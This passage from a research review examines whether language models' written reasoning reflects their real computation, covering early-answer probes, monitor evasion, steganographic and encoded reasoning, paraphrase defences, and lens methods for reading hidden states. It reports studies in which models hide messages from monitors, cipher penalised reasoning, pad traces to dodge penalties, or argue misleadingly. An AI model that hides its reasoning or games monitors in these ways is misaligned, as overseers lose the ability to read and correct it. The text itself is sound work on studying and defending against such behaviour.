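Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones, where difficulty is relative to the model. Gemma's results fit this well. On exam questions alone, the rate at which it followed the error ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. But the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, followed few errors even on tasks it usually got wrong. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the other two models' results either. Llama on the maths problems and Gemma on the hard tasks were about equally accurate, but Gemma followed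 the error more than three times as often, perhaps because a school maths problem is easy to work out again from the question.

The kind of corruption also matters. On difficult multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of misleading statements. Of the variation their statistical model explains, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of corruption. Given the 46-point gap on this one task, that split presumably depends heavily on which combinations of the two were common in their data.

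The labels are another weak point. Two people reread a random sample and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of continuations on the hard tasks, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. They found 15% for exam questions and none for school maths, so the rate still rises with difficulty, but less steeply. The labels that separate noticing an error from ignoring it are much less reliable. Among continuations that did not follow the error, the share counted as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the judge.

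A model that ignores a corrupted step may still have relied on the correct number in the original step and recalculated it only when it was missing. Jia and Mu also point out that their test covers only how the written reasoning affects the answer. A model that ignores the corrupted step could still have written an accurate account of how it solved the problem.

### Finding the answer before the text reaches it

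If a model settles on an answer at the start, its hidden states may show this well before its written reasoning gets there. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used exam questions that mostly require recall and GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

An ordinary probe on the hidden state at a single token did little better than chance. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token position, uses those weights to average the hidden states so far, and classifies the result as A, B, C or D. They trained it on reasoning cut off at random points to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. For comparison, they forced the model to answer early, as Lanham and colleagues had done. They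 also gave the same partial reasoning to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to name the answer, if any, that the model had committed to in the text.

On the exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were already quite accurate at the start, while the monitor became accurate only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative and measure it by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the probe's. For example, if the probe's accuracy rose from 80% to 100% over the course of the reasoning and the monitor's rose from 0% to 100%, the slopes would be 0.2 and 1.0, a difference of 0.8. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.417 on the exam questions but only 0.012 on the science questions, where the probe and the monitor improved together. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, which averaged 0.435 on the exam questions and 0.227 on the science questions. In smaller models of the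 DeepSeek-R1 family, the answer generally became readable later.

One exam question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of over 90% before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same.

Another question asked what a line of Python 3 code outputs. The probe initially favored an answer that assumed Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. At step 38 the model's text turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Here the written reasoning tracked a real change in the hidden states. The example also shows that a probe can be confident before the model has finished working.

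In 215 of 522 replies to exam questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. Boppana and colleagues found that the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden realization 2.0 times per 100 steps in these confident replies and 4.5 times in the others. They take this difference as evidence that such moments are genuine. Many of them probably are, but the rate in the confident replies was still nearly half as high, which suggests that quite a few occur when the model has no real doubt.

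Much of the text was also unnecessary for getting the answer right. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they used 68% fewer tokens on the exam questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### The Hidden CoT Detection Score

Singh and colleagues propose a score that combines behavioural and internal measurements. They compare a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt with its behaviour when told to reason step by step and when told to answer without reasoning. A positive score means the neutral behaviour is closer to the step-by-step behaviour, which they interpret as a sign of hidden reasoning.

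Qwen3-4B Instruct, a small model, scored between 1.79 and 2.38 on school maths problems and on questions that need several facts. Its sister model Qwen3-4B Thinking, trained to reason at length, scored 0.33 to 0.60. The second result is hard to interpret because the Thinking model still wrote about 575 tokens of reasoning when told to stop, compared with 24 for the Instruct model, so there was no proper baseline of immediate answers. Singh and colleagues therefore treat its score mainly as evidence that it reasons in much the same way whatever the prompt.

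Even the clean result measures only resemblance. It may support the claim that some hidden computation took place, but it doesn't show what the model computed or whether anyone had asked for it.

### Why text and computation come apart

A mismatch between the written reasoning and the computation does not show that the model is computing something unrelated to its task. On the New World Order question, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was misleading because it presented an answer as undecided when the model apparently already had it. But the question called for recall, so recalling the answer was the assigned task, and any wasted effort went into the visible text.

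The loan model that Ashuach and colleagues built follows a concealed rule while its reasoning cites the applicant's finances. Cutting that reasoning short would probably leave the verdict unchanged, and a probe could probably predict the verdict early on. Both results would look the same as those for the history question. The two cases differ in what the early answer depends on, and none of these measurements identifies that. To find the concealed rule, a tester could hold the applicant's finances fixed and change other details one at a time until the verdict flipped, which is essentially a hint test where the tester has to guess the hint.

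A standard hint test identifies a cause of the model's answer, because the experimenter planted the hint, but that cause may still be relevant to the task. A professor's opinion is reasonable evidence about the right answer, and a student who deferred to it without saying so would still be trying to answer the question. Copying the answer from metadata is closer to cheating, at least if the user wanted the model to solve the problem, but it is still a way of producing the answer and very different from pursuing a separate aim.

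The opposite inference also fails, because a model might need every line of its written reasoning and still compute something extra at the same time. Cutting or corrupting the text reveals only what affects the answer, and a probe that can output only A, B, C or D cannot detect a sum the model computes without writing it down. All of these tests will miss extra computation that doesn't change the answer, such as the arithmetic Claude did while copying out a sentence about a painting.

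### Tasks too hard to do silently

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) take a more optimistic view of monitoring in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Their argument relies on models having to write out any reasoning that is too hard to do silently. The hint tests are weak evidence against this, because copying a suggested answer takes hardly any reasoning. The results on harder questions mostly support it, because those were the questions where the answers of Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 depended most on the written reasoning or developed along with it.

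Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning for a hidden side task depends on how hard the side task is. A difficult visible task can force the model to write out its steps for that task while an easy side task stays hidden. In a loan model, for example, the hidden rule might only require checking one line of the application.

The argument also depends on the model being bad at disguising what it writes. It might put the steps into coded text or, more simply, leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) describes a controllability test that paired each of more than 13,000 problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. Current frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a maximum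 of 36.1% across all the models in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome", according to the research paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026).

The models had generally understood the instruction. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, and continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

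OpenAI acknowledges that these tasks are an imperfect proxy for concealment. It is hard to work through a genetics problem without mentioning chromosomes, because the problem is about them. A motive may be easier to leave out, since a model can argue for an answer without writing why it favours that answer. The loan model argues this way, although its makers trained it to do so.

The later evidence on controllability is less reassuring. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability in OLMo, but Wang and colleagues found that it can also increase it. The OLMo result came from one small model trained on mathematics, so it may not be a good guide to the broader training that commercial models receive. Recent models also did better than earlier ones in the UK institute's tests. No-CoT accuracy has grown too, so fewer tasks now require models to put their reasoning into text.

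Long, complicated concealment still seems difficult. Even the recent models struggled to sustain it in very long reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the institute's sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. That test concerned actions rather than written reasoning, but its result is consistent with elaborate plans being harder to hide.

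## Testing whether the text carries a hidden message

A model that can't finish a computation silently could still write the steps down in a form that nobody recognizes. Steganography means hiding information in something that looks innocent, such as an ordinary paragraph. Ray (2022), in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, distinguishes it from encryption and code words, which can look suspicious. Reasoning written in an obvious cipher is therefore a different problem, because an overseer can see that something is odd.

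A model might hide a message in its text for another model to read, or for itself to use a few sentences later. In the first case, it passes on a result it already has. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) study the second case, called encoded reasoning, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. In encoded reasoning, the model hides intermediate steps in its text and uses them later in the same reply.

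Only encoded reasoning lets a model continue its own computation unseen across many tokens. The number of layers limits how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything, but the text it writes can carry results past that limit. For example, an intermediate result could determine which of two equally natural ways the model begins a sentence, and the next forward pass could then build on that result. Roger and Greenblatt put the new limit at the number of layers times the number of tokens. For a model with 94 layers that writes 1,000 tokens, that is 94,000 steps instead of 94, though the real figure would be far lower because the text also has to make sense. A one-way message doesn't extend its sender's computation in this way, but two models in a long dialogue could continue each other's work.

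### A demonstration from 2023

Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's views, which it had to infer from a short biography. A user might mention being born in 1950 and disliking the president elected when they were 22. The model had to work out that the election was in 1972, recall who won, and conclude that the user was probably liberal.

Copies of the model trained to answer immediately matched the user's views 54% of the time. Other copies, trained to begin with one of 18 bland sentences that each stood for a particular election, matched them 80% of the time. A reader would see only a remark about weighing the facts. A control copy, trained to open with one of the same sentences at random, did no better than the copies that answered immediately, so the gain came from the match between sentence and election rather than from the extra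 text alone.

The 80% is an average over six training runs, and in two of them the model didn't learn to use the code accurately. If those two did no better than answering directly, the other four averaged about 93%. The hidden step is arguably outside the task, since a user who asks for an opinion hasn't asked the model to work out how they vote. But Roger and Greenblatt supplied the code, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would invent one.

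Models might learn to hide reasoning in their text because training often rewards correct answers while penalizing reasoning that graders dislike, and hiding the reasoning could satisfy both demands. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. When they penalized particular strings in reasoning that the model needed, the model substituted other strings and kept solving the task by the same method. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, classes this as ciphered reasoning rather than steganography because the symbols remain legible and an overseer can uncover their new meanings by questioning the model.

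### What models can do on request

Karpov separately measured how well models can hide a known message and how well they can work something out while hiding it. In the first, easier test, 34 models received a sequence of numbers and had to work it into a natural answer to an unrelated question. Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits without error. A monitor that saw only the question and answer, and didn't know the code, caught about 1% of its messages made of single digits. Almost every model failed on sequences of 16 or more digits.

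In the harder test, five models had to solve a hidden problem, such as an equation or a maze, while answering the unrelated question. Karpov chose problems that each model could solve with open reasoning but not when answering immediately. A reply counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor missed it, and the same model failed the problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 dots. The success rate was at most 11% for every combination of model and problem type, and usually zero.

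Karpov also counted the problems on which hidden reasoning worked and dots did not, and the reverse.

| Model | Only hidden reasoning worked | Only dots worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Karpov concludes that the dots did better throughout. The evidence is clear for the Claude models, but the 9 to 18 split on 27 problems could be due to chance, which alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Hidden reasoning also faced a stricter test, since it counted as a success only if the monitor missed it and the answer was right.

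In some failures the model refused, and in others it ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, so the low scores partly reflect noncompliance rather than inability. Karpov prompted the models but did not train them, and they predate GPT-6 Astra, which can do much more without writing out its reasoning. The gap between hiding a message and reasoning through one is probably real for the models in the table, but it may already have narrowed in newer ones.

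### Rewording the text

If a model encodes hidden steps in its choice of words, rewording the text should remove those steps. In the paraphrase test, a second model rewrites the reasoning while keeping its meaning, and the first model then answers from the rewritten version. Lanham and colleagues ran this test on their 175-billion-parameter model, rewording between 20% and 100% of its reasoning, and found no sign that the model depended on the exact phrasing.

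If accuracy falls after paraphrasing, the paraphraser may have scrambled a code, but it may also have dropped a detail that the solution needed, or the unfamiliar style may have impaired the model's performance. Testing an unrelated model on both the original text and the paraphrase helps, because a model that can't decode the hidden message should lose accuracy only if the paraphrase lost some of the ordinary meaning. If the original model's accuracy doesn't fall, it didn't depend on anything that the paraphraser removed, at least on those problems.

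How much a paraphraser removes is something researchers can measure. Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid random strings of bits in a language model's answers, had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the answers, and tried to recover the strings. If a message has *n* bits and the decoder recovers all of it in a fraction *f* of attempts, they estimate the capacity in bits as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

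For example, if a 30-bit message gets through 5% of the time, the capacity is about 1.2 bits per answer. The formula counts failed attempts as conveying no information, so it somewhat underestimates how much information gets through.

Several of the methods hid multiple bits per answer before paraphrasing. Afterwards, almost all of them hid fewer than two bits per answer, or roughly three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, 20,000 words of reasoning could carry about 360 bits, enough for about 45 characters of plain text. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless under these conditions. That seems right for long calculations, but a short message could still get through. In their demonstration, the answer depended on a single bit, which side the user was on.

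Paraphrasing works less well when a hidden message is carried by the content or order of the text rather than its wording. The paraphraser has to be too weak to decode the message and pass it on, but it may then also be too weak to replace the parts that carry it. For example, a model might choose an unusual example to illustrate an idea, or put two function calls in a particular order, and a weak paraphraser may be unable to determine whether either can be changed safely. Roger and Greenblatt also found that paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of answers to maths problems but lowered the score by 8% on general instructions.

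Using a paraphraser during training might discourage a model from drifting into private language, but the model might instead learn codes that survive rewording, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Mathew and colleagues in which badly chosen rewards led to hidden communication, and paraphrasing was not enough to prevent it. The roadmap suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If performance doesn't drop, this provides some confidence that the deployed model isn't using encoded reasoning.

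### Deleting the text or replacing it

A paraphrase test is easier to interpret if the tester also tries deleting the reasoning and replacing it with unrelated text of similar length. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the results to expect from each kind of reasoning. In the table, internalized reasoning means that the model computes silently while it writes and needs the token positions but not the words. Post-hoc reasoning means that the model had already determined its answer before writing.

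| Kind of reasoning | Delete the text | Reword it | Replace it with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accuracy falls | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Encoded | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Internalized | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| Post-hoc | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

Real models may mix these kinds, so the rows are only a guide. Deletion alone can't distinguish the first three, and an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows how misleading its results can be.

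Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning would teach Qwen3-235B to work on a second problem within its reasoning about the first. Each prompt contained two school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model wrote a passage of reasoning, or trace, for each problem and gave both answers. In one version, the model earned 1 point for a correct second answer. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how much of the first trace concerned the second problem, and the model lost 0.01 points for each point of that rating.

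The trained model answered 96.5% of the second problems correctly. Accuracy fell to 94.4% when the researchers deleted the first trace, but recovered fully when they put a single random token in its place. A random token contains no information about the second problem, so accuracy evidently depended on having some token in that position, regardless of which one. The first traces were nearly empty of content, which was an easy way to avoid the penalty.

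Another version deducted the second trace's share of the total length from the reward, to encourage the model to move its work into the first. If each trace has 100 tokens, the penalty is 0.5. Moving half of the second trace into the first would reduce the penalty to 0.25, but padding the first to 900 tokens would reduce it to 0.1 without hiding anything. Once the researchers added a monitor, the model padded the first trace. Deleting the second trace then made the second answer worse, but deleting the first did not.

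These results are limited evidence against encoded reasoning because neither reward made it necessary. In the first version, the model could do all its work on the second problem openly in the second trace. A harder test would cap the length of the second trace while a monitor checked the first. The problems were also easy enough that hidden work could have added only a few percentage points. With one model and one dataset, the experiment supports only the conclusion that reinforcement learning doesn't readily produce encoded reasoning when the model has an easier way to earn reward.

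In a third experiment, with one problem at a time, the same model did learn a cruder trick. It received a higher reward when its reasoning misled an untrained copy of itself that read the reasoning. It learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. It used the cue word to locate the correct answer. The signal was visible in the text, and a paraphrase that kept the order of the argument would probably preserve it.

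### Comparing the text with a reference

A hidden message might also show up as unusual statistics, such as too many rare words or an odd distribution of sentence openings. Classical methods for detecting steganography compare a suspect signal with a known distribution of signals that carry no hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody can supply such a distribution for a model's reasoning. Text from an earlier version of the model is an imperfect substitute, because ordinary training also changes a model's style.

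An unusual result shows that the text differs from the reference, but a new topic or writing habit could be the reason. A normal result rules out only codes that disturb the statistics the tester measured. Some codes disturb none of them. Karpov cites 2023 work by de Witt and colleagues on steganography that is undetectable even in principle.

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring hidden information by comparing how much a text helps two readers perform a task, one who can decode the message and one who can't. They call the difference the steganographic gap. In their experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the capability of the monitor. The dependence on capability can produce false alarms. A page of physics helps a physicist more than a beginner even when it contains no hidden message, so the two readers need to be similarly capable except that only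 one can decode the message.

### Using training as a test

Training a second model on the text avoids one weakness of the paraphrase test, which is that a model can be distracted by reading reasoning in an unfamiliar style. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, compared a base model fine-tuned on a reasoning model's original traces with one fine-tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's paraphrases of them. If the exact wording had carried important steps, the model trained on paraphrases should have done clearly worse. It did about as well on MATH, a set of competition problems, which suggests that encoded reasoning plays no significant role there.

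How strong that conclusion is depends on how much of a possible code the paraphrases broke. If they broke only a fifth of it, a one-point loss of accuracy could mean that encoded reasoning added five points. Even so, a small loss would mean that most of the benefit of written reasoning came from its readable content.

In a transfer test, the tester trains a model on one form of reasoning and checks whether it improves at another that it has not practised. If both draw on the same skill, practice at one should help with the other. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, Shiromani and colleagues (December 2026) use transfer effects to investigate whether a model is capable of steganographic reasoning at all. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning could use such a test to check for the ability before it causes harm.

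Improvement on the unpractised form would be evidence of a shared skill, provided that the tester rules out other explanations. Training on maths problems may just make a model better at maths, or at giving answers in the right format. Training a second copy on the same problems with ordinary reasoning would show how much of the improvement comes from these effects. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the model might use separate skills for the two forms, or the training might have been too short. In both cases, the test measures what a model can do. It doesn't show whether the model uses the skill in ordinary work, or whether it uses it for anything other than the problem it was given.

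## Reading the content of hidden states

Paraphrase and transfer tests can suggest that a model computes something its output doesn't show, but they can't identify what it computes. To learn that, researchers have to translate hidden states into a readable form. A probe detects only a property that researchers chose in advance, so it is little help to an overseer who doesn't know what to look for. A lens can return any word in the model's vocabulary, and some newer methods describe a hidden state in whole sentences.

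### From a vector to a list of words

The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the model's own last step to a vector *h* from an earlier layer. It rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by *W*, the fixed matrix that scores every token:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method assumes that a given direction in the vector stands for the same word at every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, but much less true in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of a two-step question with "Mars" as the unwritten step and "red" as the answer. The logit lens showed both words in the later layers, but in the first 58% of the network it showed only fragments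 such as "vah" and "valea".

The same study introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for the differences between layers. Suppose we nudge one number in *h* slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector, both at the same token position and, through attention, at later ones. The derivative of the final vector with respect to *h* is a square matrix that records how strongly each number in the final vector responds to each number in *h*. The researchers computed this matrix on 1,000 prompts and took the average:

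J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Each layer has its own *J*, which researchers need to compute only once per model. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

The J-lens averages the derivative over many prompts because the derivative on a single prompt mixes up what a vector represents with how the model is using it there. Suppose a direction represents "spider". On a prompt about legs, a nudge in that direction might raise the score of "8" by 5 points and the score of "spider" by 0.5. On 99 prompts about other things, it might raise "spider" by 0.5 and leave "8" unchanged. The legs prompt alone would suggest that the direction means "8", but averaged over all 100 prompts, the nudge raises "spider" by 0.5 and "8" by only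 0.05. The J-lens therefore lists the words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say, even if the model isn't about to say them.

An earlier method, the tuned lens, also has a separate map for each layer, but researchers train each map to predict the model's final output. This training favors predicting the answer early over showing the steps that lead to it. On the Mars question, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The tuned lens accurately predicts the output, but this does little to reveal hidden computation because the output is already visible.

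### The J-space

The J-lens assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than numbers in a hidden state, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any vector. The J-space includes only the vectors that combine a few directions, with no negative weights. The Claude researchers usually allow up to 25 directions, because about that many are active at once. They split each hidden state into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

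The lens leaves out most of a hidden state, but the part it covers has a disproportionate effect on multi-step reasoning. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a vector for the unwritten step without using the lens. They averaged hidden states from many prompts that implied the same concept, then subtracted the average for all concepts. The J-space part typically made up 10–15% of this vector's variance. Replacing only that part with another concept's J-space part changed the model's answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases, while replacing only the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers replaced the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the 28% fell to 6%, apparently because later layers had been copying the concept from the remainder into the J-space.

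The comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because its directions are derived from their average effect on the output. But a broader test supports the same conclusion. The researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for the words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. On school maths problems, the deletion did much less damage if the model wrote out its reasoning. Written steps can presumably replace some of the computation that otherwise happens in the J-space.

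Several unwritten steps can also appear in order. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the J-lens, 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments showed that the answer depended on these values at the same depths.

### Reasoning written in a cipher

Lenses might also help when a model does write out its reasoning but in a form that nobody can read. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13 and answer in ordinary English. ROT-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They decoded the reasoning using only the model's hidden states, and could check the results because ROT-13 is easy to reverse.

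The researchers asked the model 50 questions that each take several steps. To name the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born, for example, it has to identify Theodore Roosevelt, then New York, then Albany. The model answered 72% correctly. When the researchers applied the logit lens to its enciphered reasoning, the top token in the later layers was often the English for the word the model was partway through writing. The match was best around layer 58 of 80.

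To recover whole passages, Fang and Marks took the top token at each position, dropped repeats and low-scoring tokens, and had a small language model turn the rest into prose. A larger model then graded how well the prose matched the deciphered reasoning. Readings from layer 58 got much higher grades than readings from layer 40, and discarding the low-scoring tokens raised the grades further. The small model could have filled gaps with facts learned in training, presumably including the capital of New York. But in the Roosevelt example, the raw list of tokens already included Roosevelt, New York and Albany, in the right order.

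The method may work less well on a code that a model develops on its own. Fang and Marks started with a model that reasoned in English and lightly retrained it on enciphered copies of its own reasoning. The easiest thing for it to learn was probably to keep thinking in English and encipher the words in the last layers. Fang and Marks acknowledge that reinforcement learning could produce a code that corresponds less neatly to English, and the middle layers might then contain no English to read.

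### Numbers behind a row of dots

Filler tokens contain no information about the question, so there is no hidden message in the text to decode. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for intermediate results at the filler positions of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using questions with known steps. In one task, the model adds the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6). In another, it computes an expression such as 2·cad − 29 from a prompt that defines bec = 50, cad = 2·bec − 21 and some irrelevant variables. The steps in this example are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

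They first checked that filler helped. The table gives percentage accuracy without filler and with the best filler they tried. They tested Kimi K2 on a slightly easier version of the equations.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fact to a given number | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Add two atomic numbers | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
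| Give a letter of an unnamed element or capital | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

DeepSeek's three-point gain on atomic numbers is the net result of many changes in both directions. With counting as filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, and the reported p-value of about 0.0005 implies that about 85 went from right to wrong. Filler placed before the question gave no gain on any of these tasks. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason at length, benefited even from filler it wrote itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots first, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

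Next, the researchers measured attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40 of 61. With filler, it fell to 3–4%, while attention to the filler was 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the attention from the filler positions went to the question, so information could travel from the question through the filler to the answer. The percentages alone don't show that anything useful takes this route, since extra tokens always receive some attention.

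The logit lens provided better evidence. Brauer and colleagues ranked only the number tokens and found the layer and position where each value most often ranked first. On the 244 atomic-number questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, the first element's number ranked first in 78.7% of cases at layer 50, on the label "Filler:" just before the dots. The second element's number ranked first in 57.8% at layer 51, on one of the dots. The sum ranked first in 88.5% at layer 59, where the model writes its answer. The two atomic numbers appeared at nearly the same depth but at different positions, and the sum appeared after both.

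When DeepSeek V3 got a question wrong, both atomic numbers were usually readable, but the sum was not. Across all filler positions, the sum was among the two highest-ranked numbers in 21.7% of correct cases and 2.0% of wrong ones. In the wrong cases, the model had evidently recalled the atomic numbers but failed to add them.

On the equations, later steps appeared in deeper layers across the dots, in the same order as at the answer position without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The researchers judged this by eye from averaged plots for one task, but the pattern fits the earlier point that dots add room for computation without adding layers.

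### Swapping what the dots hold

To test whether the answer depends on these values, the researchers moved the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one question to another. For example, "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" is 128, and "the atomic number of silicon plus 93" is 107. If the dots after the Mozart question hold 35, replacing their keys and values with those from the silicon question should push the model towards 107. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases.

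The equations gave a similar result. The other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model's own answer changed in 35% of cases, but it became the other question's answer in only 6%. The answer position could still attend to the original question, so the model was presumably combining numbers from the two questions.

The researchers used a narrower version of the test to check whether the lens had identified the right positions. They paired atomic-number questions that differed only in the first element, and used 50 dots. Replacing the keys and values at all 53 filler positions moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Replacing them at only the 12 positions where the lens often showed the first element's number moved it up by 65, and replacing them at the other 41 moved it up by 12. For the second element, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect.

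These results address a doubt that Baherwani and colleagues raised when they found that Qwen3-235B benefited just as much from filler that couldn't attend to the question. At least in DeepSeek V3, the dots hold results specific to each question, and the answer partly depends on them.

### Decoding without knowing the answer

So far, the researchers had known which numbers to look for. An overseer usually wouldn't, so they also built a decoding procedure that works without labelled examples:

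1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across all the questions, which removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
3. Add up what remains over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to a second language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

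The table gives the percentage of correctly answered questions for which the procedure recovered the intermediate value. A value counted as recovered if it was among the two highest-ranked numbers or words or, when a judge was used, among the judge's top two guesses. For atomic numbers, both values had to be in the top two.

| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
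|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a given number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two atomic numbers, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

In the equations, the top five numbers included the value the model had to work out for the queried variable (79 in the example) 95% of the time. They included the value supplied in the prompt (50) only 22% of the time, so the lists don't simply repeat the prompt.

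Recovery ranges from 82% to 94% with the better judge, but some of that may come from the judge's own knowledge. Using Sonnet as the judge raised recovery of DeepSeek's atomic numbers by 47 points. To find out why, the researchers gave Sonnet altered lists. The table shows how often it still named both atomic numbers.

| List that Sonnet received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3 | 90.0 |
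| Numbers only | 36.4 | 73.1 |
| Full list with the two atomic numbers replaced at random | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| List from a different question (ten dots only) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the words, which include element names, Sonnet did about as well as no judge. It also did much worse without the right numbers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet only chooses among numbers already in the list. That seems too strong for DeepSeek, where Sonnet named both atomic numbers in 39.2% of cases after the researchers had removed them, almost certainly by recognizing the elements and recalling their numbers. Because the question names the elements, finding their names in the hidden states shows only that the model had read the question.

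The figures calculated without a judge are therefore more reliable evidence of what the model had computed, though they are rather strict. For DeepSeek, both atomic numbers were among the ten highest-ranked numbers in 76.5% of cases.

The procedure also used information that an overseer might not have. The judge's instructions for this task specified that it should give two numbers, and the subtraction needs a batch of similar questions, which someone with a single suspicious transcript wouldn't have. Without the subtraction, Sonnet scored about nine points lower on DeepSeek's atomic numbers with ten dots, so the procedure would still have worked reasonably well.

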